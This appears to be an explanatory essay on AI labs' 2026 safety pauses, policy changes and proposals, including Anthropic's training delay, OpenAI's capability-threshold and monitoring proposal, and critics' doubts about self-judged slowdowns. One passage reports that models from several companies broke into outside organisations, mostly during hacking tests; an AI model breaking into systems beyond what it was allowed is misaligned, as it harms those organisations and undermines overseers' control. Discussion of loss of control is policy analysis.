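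In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise under competitive pressure. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change had little to do with failed forecasts. A company that expects its rivals to continue has reason to think *r* will be small if it pauses alone, even if it thinks *p* is high.

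Anthropic nevertheless held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later said the company had probably given up much of a several-month lead. By June it was offering to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a programmer who doubts the companies' sincerity, calls this a promise that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

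KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations, mostly during tests of hacking ability. In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. A little over two months later, customers were using GPT-6.2 Astra, so these measures delayed OpenAI only briefly.

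On 30 November both companies published longer-term proposals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* asks for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, the company thinks people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if its developers had aligned it perfectly. That is a stronger claim than most companies had made, and it resembles what the signatories of the 2025 statement feared.

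OpenAI also wants companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, and says the first test should be whether they can reliably monitor their models. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) adds that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. The same problem led Anthropic to drop its promise in February. If all the companies follow the same rule, none of them falls behind the others by being careful.

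Amodei announced on the same day that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January. He called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, six weeks is roughly 12–23% of the lead over China.

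Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is using the delay to move more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, run its most sensitive models on restricted computers and improve its training data. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. These are specific answers to Amodei's question about what anyone would do with a pause, though many protect Anthropic against theft and only some concern loss of control.

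Anthropic has also decided to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, and would let regulators block the training of a model whose risks they found unacceptable. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A permanent ban has no condition for lifting it, so of these policies it would do the most harm if the fears behind it turned out to be wrong.

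Critics doubt that the companies should judge their own slowdowns. In September, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81 billion. On the day Amodei announced the delay, the share price rose by 15.9%. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the announcement. The post also says that in October Anthropic had already disclosed to investors, as a business risk, a delay of more than a month.

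The financial interest doesn't show that the delay was pointless, but outsiders can't easily check whether it was, because they never saw the original schedule and Anthropic decides when the work is good enough. Amodei has also promised that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi objects that Amodei explains neither why he thinks Anthropic can build it safely nor why he expects to notice if he is wrong. Unless Amodei names the evidence that would make him stop, critics can't hold him to the promise, just as they can't hold a forecaster to a warning that has no date.
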